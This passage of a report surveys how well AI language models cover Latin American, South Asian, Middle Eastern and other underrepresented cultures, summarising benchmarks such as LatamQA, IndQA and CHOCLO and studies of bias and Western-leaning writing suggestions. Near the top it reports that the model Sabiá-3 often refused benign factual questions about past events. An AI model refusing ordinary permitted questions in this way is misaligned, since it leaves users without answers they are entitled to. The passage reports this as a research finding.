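| Colombia | 115 | 2.4 |

The longer American list probably includes more obscure events, so its questions may be harder on average and the true gap may be wider than the measured one. Almost three-quarters of the Mexican questions concern 2018 to 2020, so Mexico's score mostly measures knowledge of those three years.

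One of the nine models was Sabiá-3, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained mainly on Brazilian data. It often refused to answer, even when asked about events from before its training ended, which lowered its overall score. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Gnocchi on the 29th

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of popular culture with LatamQA, a benchmark of 23,499 multiple-choice questions covering 20 countries. One question asks on which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat gnocchi (the 29th), and another asks which Chileans the insult "flaite" refers to.

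The researchers, most of them based in Chile and France, started with Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile". A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, and software trained on 500 hand-labelled articles filtered the rest. An AI model then wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. The researchers used a similar process for questions about Spain.

All nine models they tested did better on Spain than on Spanish-speaking Latin America. The table shows six of them, with error ratios calculated from the published scores:

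| Model | Brazil, in Portuguese | Spanish-speaking Latin America, in Spanish | Spain, in Spanish | Errors on Latin America for each error on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 84.3 percent | 85.4 percent | 87.6 percent | 1.2 |
| Mistral-medium | 82.6 percent | 83.9 percent | 87.1 percent | 1.2 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 percent | 82.0 percent | 86.9 percent | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 percent | 81.5 percent | 88.0 percent | 1.5 |
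| Qwen3 | 70.8 percent | 75.8 percent | 83.7 percent | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.6 percent | 71.6 percent | 81.0 percent | 1.5 |

An audit by language would miss this gap because both columns are Spanish. Nobody matched the two sets of questions for difficulty, which may explain some of the gap. Almost every developer trains on Wikipedia, so the scores probably overstate what models know about customs that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

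The study's data don't fully support two of its conclusions. Karmim and colleagues report that every model did better in the local language. This is true of the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America, but Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 and Kimi did slightly better on the Brazilian questions in English. They also report that PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, doesn't outperform Mistral-medium or GPT-4.1-mini. It scored lower than Mistral-medium, but slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini on the Latin American questions in all three languages. None of the nine models is among today's leading models.

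Other tests focus on language varieties. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) asks models, as in a dialect survey, which words people use in each country. For example, many Latin Americans call a car a *carro*, while Spaniards say *coche*. *BRoverbs* (2025) tests whether models understand Portuguese proverbs. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on Spanish varieties and on other languages of Spain and Latin America, but only three of the project's 13 institutions are Latin American.

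Giving a model web search doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) started with 400 news events per country and compared the sources behind answers from models and from search engines. The models' sources were less local and less diverse than the search engines'. A user in Chile could therefore get a current answer that still relies on foreign reporting.

### Values within the region

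Most of Latin America leans towards self-expression values, as the models do, but is more traditional than most models. Models should therefore be closest to the region's more secular countries, such as Uruguay and Chile, and further from more religious ones, such as Guatemala and Nicaragua.

Uruguay was one of GPT's two nearest neighbours in Atari and colleagues' comparison. Chile was DeepSeek-R1's second-best match in Liu and colleagues' comparison, although the world average matched Chile better than the model did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large amount of Spanish text online may help explain the match. If so, other Spanish-speaking countries should also score high, but Chile was the only one among the six best matches.

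The evidence for the second part is weaker. Bolivia, Guatemala and Nicaragua were all in the same survey wave, and none was among DeepSeek-R1's six worst matches, which were all in Asia and North Africa. The model could still match these three countries much less closely than it matches Chile. The cultural map would probably show a larger gap than Liu and colleagues' 144 questions did, because religion is central to one of the map's two axes.

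The distance also depends on which rich country a model resembles. Colombia is more than twice as far from Sweden as from the United States on the cultural fixation index. A model that answered like Swedes would therefore be much further from Colombians than one that answered like Americans, though people might call both models "Western".

Writing in Spanish doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues found that using the language of a country's questionnaire improved the match in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons across ten countries. But a Bolivian and a Uruguayan might type exactly the same Spanish prompt. To answer them differently, the model would need to be given the user's country or detect regional words. Latinobarómetro could help researchers check the match for individual countries, at least on political questions.

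### Indigenous languages

Roughly 8 million people speak Quechua, 6 million speak Guaraní and 1.7 million speak Nahuatl. About 30 Maya languages have about 6 million speakers in total. Quechua and Nahuatl are each a group of varieties, and speakers of distant varieties may not understand one another. A model that scores well in one variety may therefore do worse in others.

Measurements of model performance are scarce and mostly old. AmericasNLI, a 2021 test with the same kind of task as AfriXNLI, covers ten Indigenous languages, including Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl, but no Maya language. XLM-R, a leading multilingual model of the time, averaged about 38 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models have improved much since then, so this result is only a historical baseline.

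Tests in Spanish don't measure whether a model understands Indigenous languages. LatamQA includes questions about the *machi*, a Mapuche healer, and about the Bacab, who protect bees in Maya tradition. A model could answer both correctly without understanding Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, or any Maya language. *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026), from the Colombian magazine Semana, reports on an initiative to train an AI to speak Indigenous languages.

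### How Latam-GPT was made

The region's best-known attempt to remedy its underrepresentation in AI models is Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented in February 2026. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries supported the project. *What is Latam-GPT* (De Santos Pascual, 2026) describes the model as mainly a base for other applications.

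CENIA built the model by further training Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, on about 297 billion tokens and then on examples of following instructions. In *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), who led the pretraining team, puts the cost of the further pretraining at about $360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would have cost about $1.2 million.

An early version of the training data had 2,645,500 documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. AI News' *Latam GPT the free open source and collaborative AI of Latin America* (2025) gives the largest contributors, and the last two columns are calculated from its figures:

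| Country | Documents | Share of all documents | Documents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 685,000 | 26 percent | 3,200 |
| Mexico | 385,000 | 15 percent | 2,900 |
| Spain | 325,000 | 12 percent | 6,800 |
| Colombia | 220,000 | 8 percent | 4,100 |

Even this Latin American collection had about twice as many documents per person from Spain as from Brazil or Mexico. The final version may differ. A copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face lists 20 countries and territories, not including Spain, but gives no breakdown by country. Haiti, with nearly 12 million people, isn't on the list, although the project also aims to represent the Caribbean.

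Latam-GPT's documentation lists Indigenous peoples as a topic in the training data, but the model officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that the team is also working on Indigenous languages.

### What the regional training added

CENIA released the model on June 1, 2026 without any test results. vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, an independent evaluation on a researcher's blog, compared it with three other open models on tests in Spanish. Two of the tests came from CENIA. CHOCLO's questions come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, while Trueque's come from conversations with Latin American users, which people then checked. An AI judge marked the answers to both:

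| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions on Latin America) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (500 questions on Latin America) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

According to the evaluation, Latam-GPT leads on CHOCLO because of its regional training data. But Llama, which started from the same base model and didn't have this extra training, scored only 1.9 points lower. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points and Llama beat it by 6.3, perhaps because larger models can store more obscure facts. On Trueque, Latam-GPT's lead over Llama is small enough to be chance, and Gemma, which is less than half Latam-GPT's size, beat it by 12.8 points.

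Latam-GPT's losses were larger than its gains. It scored 15.7 points below Llama on exam questions and 10 points below in maths. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had already learned. Florez reports that accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 73 to 63 percent during development, and that the team mixed science and maths back into the training text to limit the damage. Differences in post-training could also have contributed, since Meta and CENIA each did their own.

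Further training can help more when the original model has little ability in the language. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini took a small model trained almost entirely on English and trained it further on Portuguese text, which substantially improved its performance in Portuguese. Llama 3.1 already performed well in Spanish, so CENIA had less room to improve it.

The evaluation didn't include any frontier models, and Karmim and colleagues left Latam-GPT's row in their results blank. But a mid-sized open model already beats Latam-GPT on Trueque, so the leading commercial models probably would too.

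The project may still be useful for building expertise. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* argues that this is its main value, and credits it with research networks across 15 countries and practical training for hundreds of specialists. It has done less to reduce dependence on American companies. LatamGPT is built on one of Meta's models and already runs on Microsoft's cloud, and in October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide another $250,000 in computing credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

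The training data could have a wider effect than the model. If CENIA publishes the data as planned, developers could use it to further train models that Latin Americans already use, or let those models look up facts in it. Looking facts up would also avoid the forgetting that comes with further training.

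## Coverage of South Asia

About two billion people, a quarter of humanity, live in South Asia. They speak many languages, whereas most Latin Americans share one or two. Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil each have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers but little web text relative to that number.

India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025). Many Indians use AI in English or in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, although only about one in ten reported speaking English in the 2011 census. With older models, they had a reason to prefer English. When Tanwar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the birth years of past leaders from nine countries, it picked the right answer 62 percent of the time in English and 47 percent in Hindi.

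### What an Indian average hides

The Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) reports that 39 percent of Indian adults described themselves as vegetarian, including 92 percent of Jains, 44 percent of Hindus and 8 percent of Muslims. A model could match the national figure and still be wrong about what most Muslim families eat.

National averages for India combine groups as large as countries. The 2011 census counted 172 million Muslims and 201 million members of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the Dalit communities that others once treated as "untouchable". States also differ in language, food and family customs. The World Values Survey conducted its latest Indian interviews only in Hindi, so its average is particularly unreliable for the south and the north-east. The 0.82-point gap that Jeripity Venkata reported between AI advice and Indian values is even less reliable,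 because most of it comes from the wrong survey questions.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), a study of how models retell Indian oral traditions, describes an earlier project called TALES, in which 108 native speakers from 71 regions made 2,925 annotations of cultural misrepresentation in 540 AI-written stories, an average of more than five per story. The English stories contained more culturally specific material than those in Indian languages, so writing in a regional language doesn't guarantee regional content.

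### Writing with AI suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how AI affects Indian users. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, completed four short writing tasks in English. They described a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. The others wrote without help.

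Suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 percent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (about 30 percent). The difference in savings was not statistically significant. The study nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more, because they wrote faster per accepted suggestion. That measure divides a person's whole writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, so it automatically falls for people who accept more. Indians accepted 25 percent of suggestions and Americans 19 percent. Measured by time per task, both groups gained a similar amount, although Indians let the model write more of their text.

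To measure style, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then compared essays on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of this rise was a general loss of variety.

Comparing aided essays from each country with unaided essays from the other shows a stronger shift towards American style. Indian writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, while American writing moved 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing. Both effects were small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

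The leave requests show a clearer change, even though they contain few obvious cultural references. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors correctly classified 83 percent of the unaided emails but only 60 percent of the aided ones, for which always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

Two essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show how cultural detail can disappear when people write with AI suggestions. A participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival. The model's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, and its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions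 chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's tastes.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

Later studies support parts of the finding, but none of the three below tests whether a current frontier model changes Indian writing.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 73 Indians and 76 Americans, again with GPT-4o. AI text made up 44 percent of the Indians' essays and 18 percent of the Americans'. This repeats the finding that Indians rely more on suggestions. But everyone in the study wrote with AI, so it can't show whether AI changed their style.

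The study tested a possible remedy by showing some participants, before they wrote, a chart of the values the AI supposedly held, based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. AI text made up 36 percent of the essays by Indians who saw the chart first, compared with 51 percent for those who saw no chart. For Americans, the shares were 11 and 22 percent. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, and showing participants the chart after they had answered a values survey worked less well.

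*Fluent but Foreign*, which shares two researchers with the first study, compared GPT-4o with Sarvam-M, a model from the Indian company Sarvam. Its group that wrote without AI had 24 people and its GPT-4o group had 36, the same sizes as in the first study, so they may be the same people. Essays written with Sarvam-M were barely closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559).

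Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a festival was usually Diwali, but 92 percent of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, as if for the Fourth of July. Telling the model that the user was Indian made every first suggestion Indian, but the descriptions still included phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

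The most recent evidence comes from *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), in which 175 employees in Japan and the United States wrote to a supervisor in their own language, first alone and then with AI drafts. The drafts came from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite requests.

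With the direct draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words than when writing alone. With the polite draft, Americans used 4.9 more. Drafts that matched the writer's own culture changed their writing much less. The effect therefore isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. It is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, and draft text made up more than 85 percent of the average email.

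### IndQA and SANSKRITI

OpenAI released IndQA in November 2025 to test knowledge and reasoning about Indian life. It has 2,278 questions in ten domains, including food, law, religion and literature. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include journalists, poets, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies Odishan temples. They wrote the questions in Indian languages, English or Hinglish instead of translating an American test.

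For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each criterion a number of points. An AI model then checks which criteria an answer meets:

score = points for criteria met ÷ total points available

If a question is worth ten points, an answer that meets criteria worth four scores 40 percent. This method gives credit for partly correct answers, but it depends on an AI judge.

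The Indian exam-preparation site Adda247 lists these launch scores:

| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 34.9 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 percent |
| Grok 4 | 28.5 percent |
| OpenAI o3 | 28.1 percent |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 percent |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 percent |

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This lowered the scores, so they don't mean that GPT-5 was wrong about India two-thirds of the time. The same filter may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Gemini and Grok. Questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Hindi than in Odia wouldn't prove that a model is better at Hindi. All seven models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

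IndQA covers ten of India's 22 official languages, plus English and Hinglish. It omits Urdu, which about 51 million Indians gave as their mother tongue in 2011, most of them Muslims.

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an academic benchmark from India, covers places more evenly. It has 21,853 multiple-choice questions on 16 subjects, such as rituals, cuisine and dance, from all 28 states and eight union territories. Many of the models tested struggled with region-specific questions. As with other multiple-choice tests, a high score wouldn't show that a model could explain these customs in its own words.

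### Caste and religion

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as Indian weddings. They compared the characters' religions and castes with census figures. Hindus and members of dominant castes made up a larger share of the characters than of the population, and prompts that encouraged diversity had limited and inconsistent effects.

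A model's descriptions of a country can concentrate on one group within it. About 80 percent of Indians are Hindu, so a model that described every Indian wedding as Hindu would leave out about one Indian in five.

Other tests look for stereotypes. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2024) gives models pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named and counts how often the models prefer the stereotypical one. GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-2 preferred it for 63 to 79 percent of the sentences about caste and 69 to 72 percent of those about religion.

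Newer models aren't necessarily better at avoiding caste stereotypes. In a 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review, Nilesh Christopher reported that GPT-5 chose the stereotype in 80 of 105 sentences about caste. For example, it completed "The clever man is" with "Brahmin", the highest-ranking group of castes, instead of "Dalit". GPT-4o had refused many of the same prompts. Because the test forced a choice, it shows an association in the model but doesn't measure how often users encounter it. Indian surnames often indicate caste, so a fuller test would change only the surname in a job application or a request for marriage advice.

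### Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka

Studies often use India to represent the whole region. It is the only South Asian country among the ten in Jeripity Venkata's audit and the nine in Tanwar and colleagues' test. This is risky, because Pakistan is much further from the United States than India is on the cultural fixation index.

**Bangladesh** has about 175 million people and more Bengali speakers than India. But IndQA's experts are all Indian, so its Bengali questions can't show what a model knows about Bangladesh. Word choice in Bengali can also signal religion, as Hindus usually call water *jol* and Muslims usually call it *pani*. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) found that tools for rating the emotional tone of Bengali text treated similar sentences differently depending on the religion, gender or nationality they expressed.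 These were specialised tools, so chatbots need a separate test.

**Pakistan** has about 250 million people, and Punjabi is their most common mother tongue. Pakistanis write Punjabi in a Perso-Arabic script, while Indians mostly use Gurmukhi, so a model that scores well on IndQA's Punjabi questions may not do as well with Punjabi as written in Pakistan. *PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) has 17,180 questions in English and Urdu about stereotypes relevant to Pakistan, including those about region and religion. It measures bias rather than knowledge of everyday life, and none of its questions are in Punjabi.

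The evidence is most limited for **Nepal**, which was missing from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Its 2021 census recorded 124 mother tongues, and fewer than half of the population reported Nepali as theirs. INCLUDE, the collection of local exams, has questions in Nepali, but these provide little evidence about the country's other languages or about family life. IndQA leaves out Nepali, although it is also an official language of India.

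**Sri Lanka** was missing from the same survey wave. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) tests models on more than 7,000 school exam questions in Sinhala, the majority language. Two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 67 and 62 percent, and had particular difficulty with the humanities. On everyday questions about Sri Lanka in the extended BLEnD test, GPT-4.1 did better in English than in Tamil, so some of its errors came from the language. The Tamil questions in IndQA come from India, so they don't make up for the missing coverage of Sri Lanka.

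### Indian data and models

India has the region's largest efforts to build its own data and models. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released IndicTrans2 in 2023, the first open translation model for all 22 official languages. The lab's IndicVoices project has recorded thousands of hours of speech from more than 16,000 people. The government's Bhashini platform offers translation and speech tools for public services. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, and later chose Sarvam to build a national language model.

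The results are better for language than for culture. *Fluent but Foreign* compared six Indian models with six global ones. On the cultural map, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models were when the prompt named no country. The researchers also compared four Indian models with the global models they were built on, using questions about customs from *CulturalBench*:

| Original model and Indian version | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
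|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 percent | 69 → 59 percent |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 percent | 69 → 70 percent |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 percent | 82 → 74 percent |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 percent | 92 → 87 percent |

The test has only 46 questions about India, so a difference of two or three points is about one question. The table is evidence that Indian training added little cultural knowledge, but not that it generally removed any. The loss was larger on 29 etiquette scenarios, such as whether a guest in India may pass the salt with the left hand. When only the country was named, Sarvam-M got 35 percent right, close to chance, while the Mistral model got 61 percent.

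Matching Indian opinion isn't always desirable either. In a Pew survey, 53 percent of Indians called military rule a good way to govern. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, while 63 percent of Americans chose that answer.

*Fluent but Foreign* attributes the weak results to training data, since several developers translated English instruction datasets into Hindi. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by changing the training data. AI-generated text could also contribute. For *BhashaKritika* (2025), a synthetic training dataset for Indian languages, researchers told a model to take on an Indian persona and write articles that include Indian cultural norms. If that model already portrays India generically, models trained on its articles may learn to do the same, even if the articles are in fluent Marathi or Telugu.

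In February 2026 Sarvam, which had previously adapted foreign models, presented models with 30 and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. *Fluent but Foreign* tested only the earlier generation, so its results don't show whether training a model in India from the start works better than adapting a foreign one.

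## Populations that country averages and common tests miss

Most of the tests described so far compare a model with whole countries, and a country's average can hide large groups whose views or language the model handles badly. Common tests also skip some regions almost entirely and include very few Indigenous people.

### How much a person's country explains

To find out how much country matters, Wightman and colleagues compared their ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They compared each model's most common answer to a question with each person's answer, using nearly the same similarity formula as Zhang, Xu and Zhang, in which identical answers score 1. A person's alignment score is the average over all questions. The table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models:

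| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education and were higher for people in white-collar jobs.

The researchers then tested how well they could predict a person's score from the person's country. The explained share compares two sets of prediction errors:

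explained share = 1 − (squared errors using country ÷ squared errors using the overall average)

Suppose the squared errors add up to 100 when everyone is predicted to give the overall average answer, and to 80 when each person is predicted to give their country's average answer. Country then explains 20 percent of the variation. To avoid counting chance patterns, the researchers fitted each prediction on nine-tenths of the respondents and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested everyone.

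Country explained between 7.3 percent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in scores, so at least 72 percent of the variation was among people in the same country. Country alone still predicted scores about as well as, or better than, all 15 personal characteristics combined. Together, country and personal characteristics explained 27.8 to 42.8 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

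These shares overlap, so they can't be added. If country alone explained 20 percent, personal characteristics 18 percent and both together 30 percent, 8 percentage points could be due to either. Bulgarians might score low, for example, because fewer of them have degrees. To check this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people. The spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

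The result depends on the questions and on how a model uses the answer scale. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about abstract personal values. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the midpoint, which is never far from anyone's answer, so their scores partly reflect how extreme each respondent's answers were. The researchers found that this effect didn't explain their main results.

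These percentages may not hold outside Europe. Adding Egypt and Japan to the sample would probably increase the differences between countries, while adding India would introduce large differences between regions of one country. The 15 characteristics also leave out caste, which matters greatly in South Asia. Wightman and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with Afrobarometer or Latinobarómetro.

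### African American Language in training data

A group can also differ from the national average in its language. Many African Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched for it in 12 mainly English collections of training text. A program classified between 0.007 percent (in RedPajama) and 0.18 percent (in RedPajama-v2) of documents as African American Language. The share was 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a baseline that keeps only educational text.

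The roughly 48 million Black Americans make up about 3 percent of the world's English speakers. If all of them used African American English, its representation ratio would be between 0.002 and 0.06. Not all do, and many who speak it write in mainstream English, so the ratio overstates how underrepresented it is.

But the program also counted many texts that aren't in African American Language. Three native speakers judged 1,054 texts from versions of C4, a widely used collection. They found features of the variety in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23.0 percent of those above 90 percent. Many of the other texts above 90 percent were lists of search terms or rappers' names. One of the study's examples of hip hop lyrics, with the line "Catch am, catch am!", appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin.

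C4's developers filtered out pages containing words on a block list, which cut the total number of documents by about 8 percent but the number classified as African American Language by 37 percent. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters that developers use to select good text, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. The researchers report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, but the three judges barely agreed on which ones.

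Models' writing shows a similar shortage. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in this dialect used too few of its grammatical features. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), three small models described the writers of 15 pairs of sentences, each pair matching African American English with a standard version. The models chose words such as "lazy" more often for writers of the African American English sentences and "intelligent" more often for writers of the standard ones. Fifteen pairs are too few to show how common this is, and the models had to choose from a list of adjectives.

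### The Middle East and Central Asia

Eriksson and colleagues found that models made larger errors about everyday norms in less developed societies. Most of this pattern disappeared after accounting for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied between scenarios. Models may therefore do badly on a less developed society mainly because its norms are unusual. The models were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, but the survey left out kissing in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and flirting in Kuwait.

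*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, the average match (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine. Neither place was in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, so their data presumably come from the study's other source, the Arab Opinion Index. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which questions people in each place answered.

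Leading models do much better on Arab customs. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, wrote 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, such as one about a wedding in the United Arab Emirates. Each has a version in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and one in the local dialect. Models chose the culturally appropriate reply from three options:

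| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 percent | 94.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 percent | 93.9 percent |
| Hala-9B (Arabic) | 77.9 percent | 73.3 percent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 percent | 60.9 percent |
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic) | 41.8 percent | 39.8 percent |

The study concludes that models do worse in dialect than in Standard Arabic, but GPT-5 did slightly better in dialect. GPT-5's errors were mostly about local detail. In Standard Arabic, it got 9.2 percent of conversations about one country's customs wrong, compared with 3.4 percent of other conversations. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the smaller models' scores. When the prompt named the region and country, the Arabic model Fanar-1-9B's score in Standard Arabic rose from 39.1 to 61.8 percent.

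Fewer tests cover Central Asia. Kyrgyz has about four million speakers, and *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions from Kyrgyzstan's national exams. The best of 12 commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 66.8 percent across nine subjects without worked examples. On Kyrgyz literature, the 12 models scored only 31 to 49 percent.

Turatali and colleagues suggest that low scores in Kyrgyz language and literature result from a lack of Kyrgyz training data. The literature results fit this explanation, but Claude scored 82 percent on Kyrgyz language and 81 percent on Kyrgyz history, well above its 53 percent in mathematics. Each score comes from a sample of 100 questions, so small differences mean little. The models are also about a year old, and school exams cover little of family life or values.

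### Southeast Asia and the Pacific

Southeast Asia has 11 countries and more than 1,300 languages, according to *Rice-VL* (2025), a test of how well models understand pictures from the region. Few tests cover even its main languages. *DeepSEA* (2026) identifies only two earlier datasets that include all 12 languages it studied, one for translation and one for reading comprehension.

Myanmar, in mainland Southeast Asia, was among the countries whose survey answers DeepSeek-R1 matched worst in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *LaoBench* (2025) reports that leading models did substantially worse in Lao than human experts, especially on questions that required cultural knowledge.

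*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could tell if one statement follows from another, using statements about life in eight Southeast Asian countries. All the models scored low, and step-by-step reasoning helped little, so the researchers attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge. But prompts that drew attention to the culture did improve the scores. Unless those prompts supplied the facts, the models must already have contained some relevant knowledge that the other prompts didn't draw out.

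*IndoBias* (2026) measured stereotypes about 336 demographic groups in Indonesia. The direction of a model's bias varied with the language of the test, so an English-only test could miss a prejudice that appears in Indonesian or a regional language, or find one that doesn't appear in those languages.

Evidence is thinnest for the Pacific. The latest World Values Survey includes Australia and New Zealand but no Pacific island country, and no published study seems to compare a model's values with those of people in Papua New Guinea, Fiji or Vanuatu. The closest result comes from a language test. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) cites a test of 96 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.29 on Papuan languages and 0.34 on Australian ones, compared with 0.55 on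 Indo-European languages.

Hsieh and Lian suggest that the scores may be low partly because these languages are so different from the ones the model handles best. But Gemini scored highest, at 0.70, on language isolates, which have no known relatives. The puzzles cover more than 90 languages, so each family's average may depend on very few languages.

A shortage of recordings also limits what developers can build. *QuaSR* (2026) used labelled speech in four languages of Vanuatu, ranging from 1 hour for Nguna to 15 hours for Nafsan. The African Next Voices project recorded an average of about 500 hours per language.

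### Indigenous peoples and small societies

National surveys include too few members of small peoples to describe them. A people who make up 0.5 percent of a country's population would account for seven or eight respondents in a sample of 1,500. Most small peoples' languages also fall below the World Values Survey's threshold for translation, which is 15 percent of the country's population.

The ethnographic databases described earlier cover many of these societies, but researchers have hardly used them to test what models know. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared models' labels for passages from eHRAF World Cultures with human labels and found that the models did poorly. This tests how well models interpret a text they are given. No published test seems to measure whether models' own answers about marriage or kinship cover the range of human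 customs.

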